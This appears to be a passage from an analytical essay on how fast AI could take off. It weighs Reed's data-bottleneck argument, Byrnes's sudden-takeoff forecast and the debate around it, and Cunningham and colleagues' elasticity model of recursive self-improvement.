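Reed doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap either. Practising in a simulation doesn't guarantee that a system is improving at the real task. On one programming benchmark he mentions, the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automated graders accepted. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as whether they will buy a new product. Reed likes to plan his strategy for the board game Twilight Imperium weeks ahead, but his plans hardly last beyond the first few minutes of a twelve-hour game.

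Reed considers the reply that an AI could develop a superb method of learning on the job, leave the datacenter and then pick up everything else quickly. He doubts that researchers could tell which learning method was best without testing them on a varied set of real problems, like those evolution provided. This argument is less convincing, because our ancestors' problems did not include chemistry or company law, yet people learn both. Four months after Reed's essay, GPT-6 Astra also did well at unfamiliar games, but Reed is mainly concerned with work where goals are vaguer and feedback is slower.

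Reed's argument also mostly doesn't apply to AI research. An automated researcher can test inside the datacenter whether a new training method reaches the same loss with less compute. So AI could quickly get better at improving AI while remaining poor at running a company. He expects superintelligence to come eventually, through wide use in the economy. That might not take very long, since one model can work for millions of customers at once, but this wouldn't shorten any single drug trial or building project.

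Eth and Davidson want someone to monitor research inside AI companies, because software could improve too fast for rules based on hardware to work. Reed thinks the growing attention to what companies do internally may be misplaced, and that organisations with records of real work have more power over AI progress than they realise.

### A new kind of learner

Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff for a reason that has little to do with r. In the usual story, improvements to AI get much harder to find, but the number of automated researchers grows even faster. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that once someone finds the right kind of learning algorithm, the remaining improvements will be easy. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most two years and 30 person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027* puts that stage at millions of person-years.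 The new AI could speed up research too, but he thinks the decisive change would already have happened.

He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train such a system to human level, though developers would probably use more hardware to finish in a couple of weeks. If the finished system's training had not covered cryptocurrency, it would spend a day reading and experimenting, and then understand the subject better than any human expert.

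Byrnes writes more about computing and research than about data, but his comparison with the brain implies that little data is needed. One of his examples is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without growing up with a grammatical language. A language model trained on text without grammar wouldn't invent a grammar. The example is good evidence that people do more than imitate, but the children had each other to talk to, so it doesn't show what a learner could do alone.

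A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that weaker versions of the new method would come first. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a brain. A company with a large cluster would have used a cruder version to automate much of AI research long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation of human text, which would make it useful earlier and the jump in capability more gradual.

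Byrnes thought imitation would hinder learning, because a clever person who hears something they don't understand asks what it means instead of learning to repeat it. The commenter answered that people do learn from imitation, and that language models trained on large amounts of other people's code also improve at many other tasks. The evidence from language models supports the commenter's view that imitation is useful, but it can't show whether imitation would help a kind of learner that nobody has built.

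Another commenter pointed out that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of separately useful parts. If engineers found these parts one at a time, progress would be gradual. A third commenter replied that engineers developed the steam engine step by step from cruder machines, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

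They also disagreed about AlphaZero, which Byrnes used as an analogy for an AI that has difficulty reaching human level and then passes it easily. The first commenter estimated that a Go program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best. For AI in general, the commenter expected slower gains of about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, the same improvement, from 2 to 7.5 standard deviations above the median, would take about 40,000 times as much computing.

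Whether that is a lot depends on how much computing the first human-level system needs. If it runs on one gaming card, the largest AI companies already own enough chips to multiply its computing by 40,000. If it fills a datacenter, they would have to wait years for enough chips to do the same. Byrnes's forecast therefore depends heavily on his low estimate for computing, which rests on an understanding of the brain that other researchers may not share.

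The new method might also differ less from current ones than Byrnes expects. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the main discoveries behind current models, from neural networks in the 1950s to reasoning models in 2024. It predicts that AGI will use neural networks, as the brain does, and probably deep learning. If so, developers could reuse many of their tools and chips. That might bring the new method sooner, but its arrival would be less abrupt than Byrnes predicts.

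Byrnes doesn't think we can learn much about his scenario from the long history of small improvements to language models. In a note added to his essay in July 2026, he refers to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and argues that this history, to the extent it is real, comes from those models' dependence on data and computing.

### When a large stock of data speeds takeoff up

Machines' need for data could also make a takeoff faster, because it has led companies to collect trillions of words of text. If someone invented a machine that learned as efficiently as a child, it could start training on that text the same day.

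In the invented formula, making a learner 1,000 times as efficient with data has the same effect as giving it 1,000 times as much data. If the exponent on data is 0.4, research ability would rise by a factor of 1,000^0.4, or about 16, before the new system had done any research. If the exponent is 0.2, it would rise about fourfold. So the more research depends on data, the more slowly software can improve while data stays fixed, and the more research ability jumps when someone learns to use the data better.

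A 16-fold jump is probably too high an estimate for a gain of that size, because much of the text is repetitive and a better learner would exhaust it sooner. The jump would also be uneven, largest in subjects that people have written about in detail and smallest in those where, as Reed argues, nobody has recorded the work.

### Forecasting without the distinction

Many forecasters plot a measure of capability over time and extend the line, without trying to separate learning ability from accumulated content. One such measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

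This approach is reasonable as long as software, data and computing keep growing together as they have. If models gain ten points a year, next year's forecast doesn't depend on which input produced the gain. The commenter who debated Byrnes argues similarly that an AI that learns a job directly and one that builds its own training course for it are equally useful if both methods are quick and cheap.

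But a trend line can't show what happens when the mixture changes. Progress would fall below the line if companies ran short of useful data, and rise above it if AI made researchers much more productive. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) gives the second possibility as its reason for studying feedback, since capabilities have already grown rapidly for five years and METR wants to know whether that growth will speed up.

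### How strong the feedback is in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a more detailed model. They measure each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stay the same. In their baseline model, this happens if:

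self-feedback + (effect of capabilities on research × effect of algorithms on capabilities) > 1

Self-feedback is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones when everything else stays the same. In most industries it is well below 1, because earlier discoveries have used up the easier ideas. The term in brackets represents the loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms.

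This rule gives the same result for the worked example. An r of 1.4 corresponds to a self-feedback of about 0.29. With fixed data, the loop through capabilities adds 0.6, for a total of 0.89. If data grows with software, the loops add 0.8, for a total of 1.09. Automating all the research therefore isn't enough for an explosion, though the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

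In Cunningham and colleagues' model, data helps to turn algorithms into capabilities, so a data shortage could make better algorithms less effective at improving capabilities. They note that researchers disagree about how likely this is. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress and found that most of it had the same effect as adding data, which would make a shortage easier to overcome. Millidge and others attribute more of the progress to data. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for data collection funded by AI's earnings, which resembles the growing supply in the worked example.

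In their rough calibration, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. If these rates compound, a ten-point gain makes research about 2.4 times as productive, less than the factor of 4 needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

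The gap is not very reassuring, because the 9% has been rising and the calculation is crude. An engineer who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run the experiment, so the true effect on research could be lower. METR's note, by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose". It lists data, training compute, experiments and the compute for running AI researchers among the things that might make an acceleration fade. But it doesn't treat the evidence for any of these bottlenecks as overwhelming, and it doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

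Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own systems and that this is speeding up the work. Anthropic adds that no system can yet design and develop its successor entirely by itself, and that this capability is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. This is a company's account of its own products, and faster work doesn't necessarily mean larger improvements from one model to the next.

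Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing training code, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could pass their threshold in narrow capabilities but change the rest of the world much more slowly, which is close to what Reed expects.

AI companies could reduce some of this uncertainty, without revealing how they train their models, by disclosing how they divide research spending between people, data and different uses of computing. This is one of the figures Cunningham and colleagues ask for. In a formula like the worked example's, a company that spends efficiently puts a share of its budget into data equal to data's exponent. A share of 40% would therefore support the example's invented exponent of 0.4, while 10% would suggest that fixed data slows progress much less.
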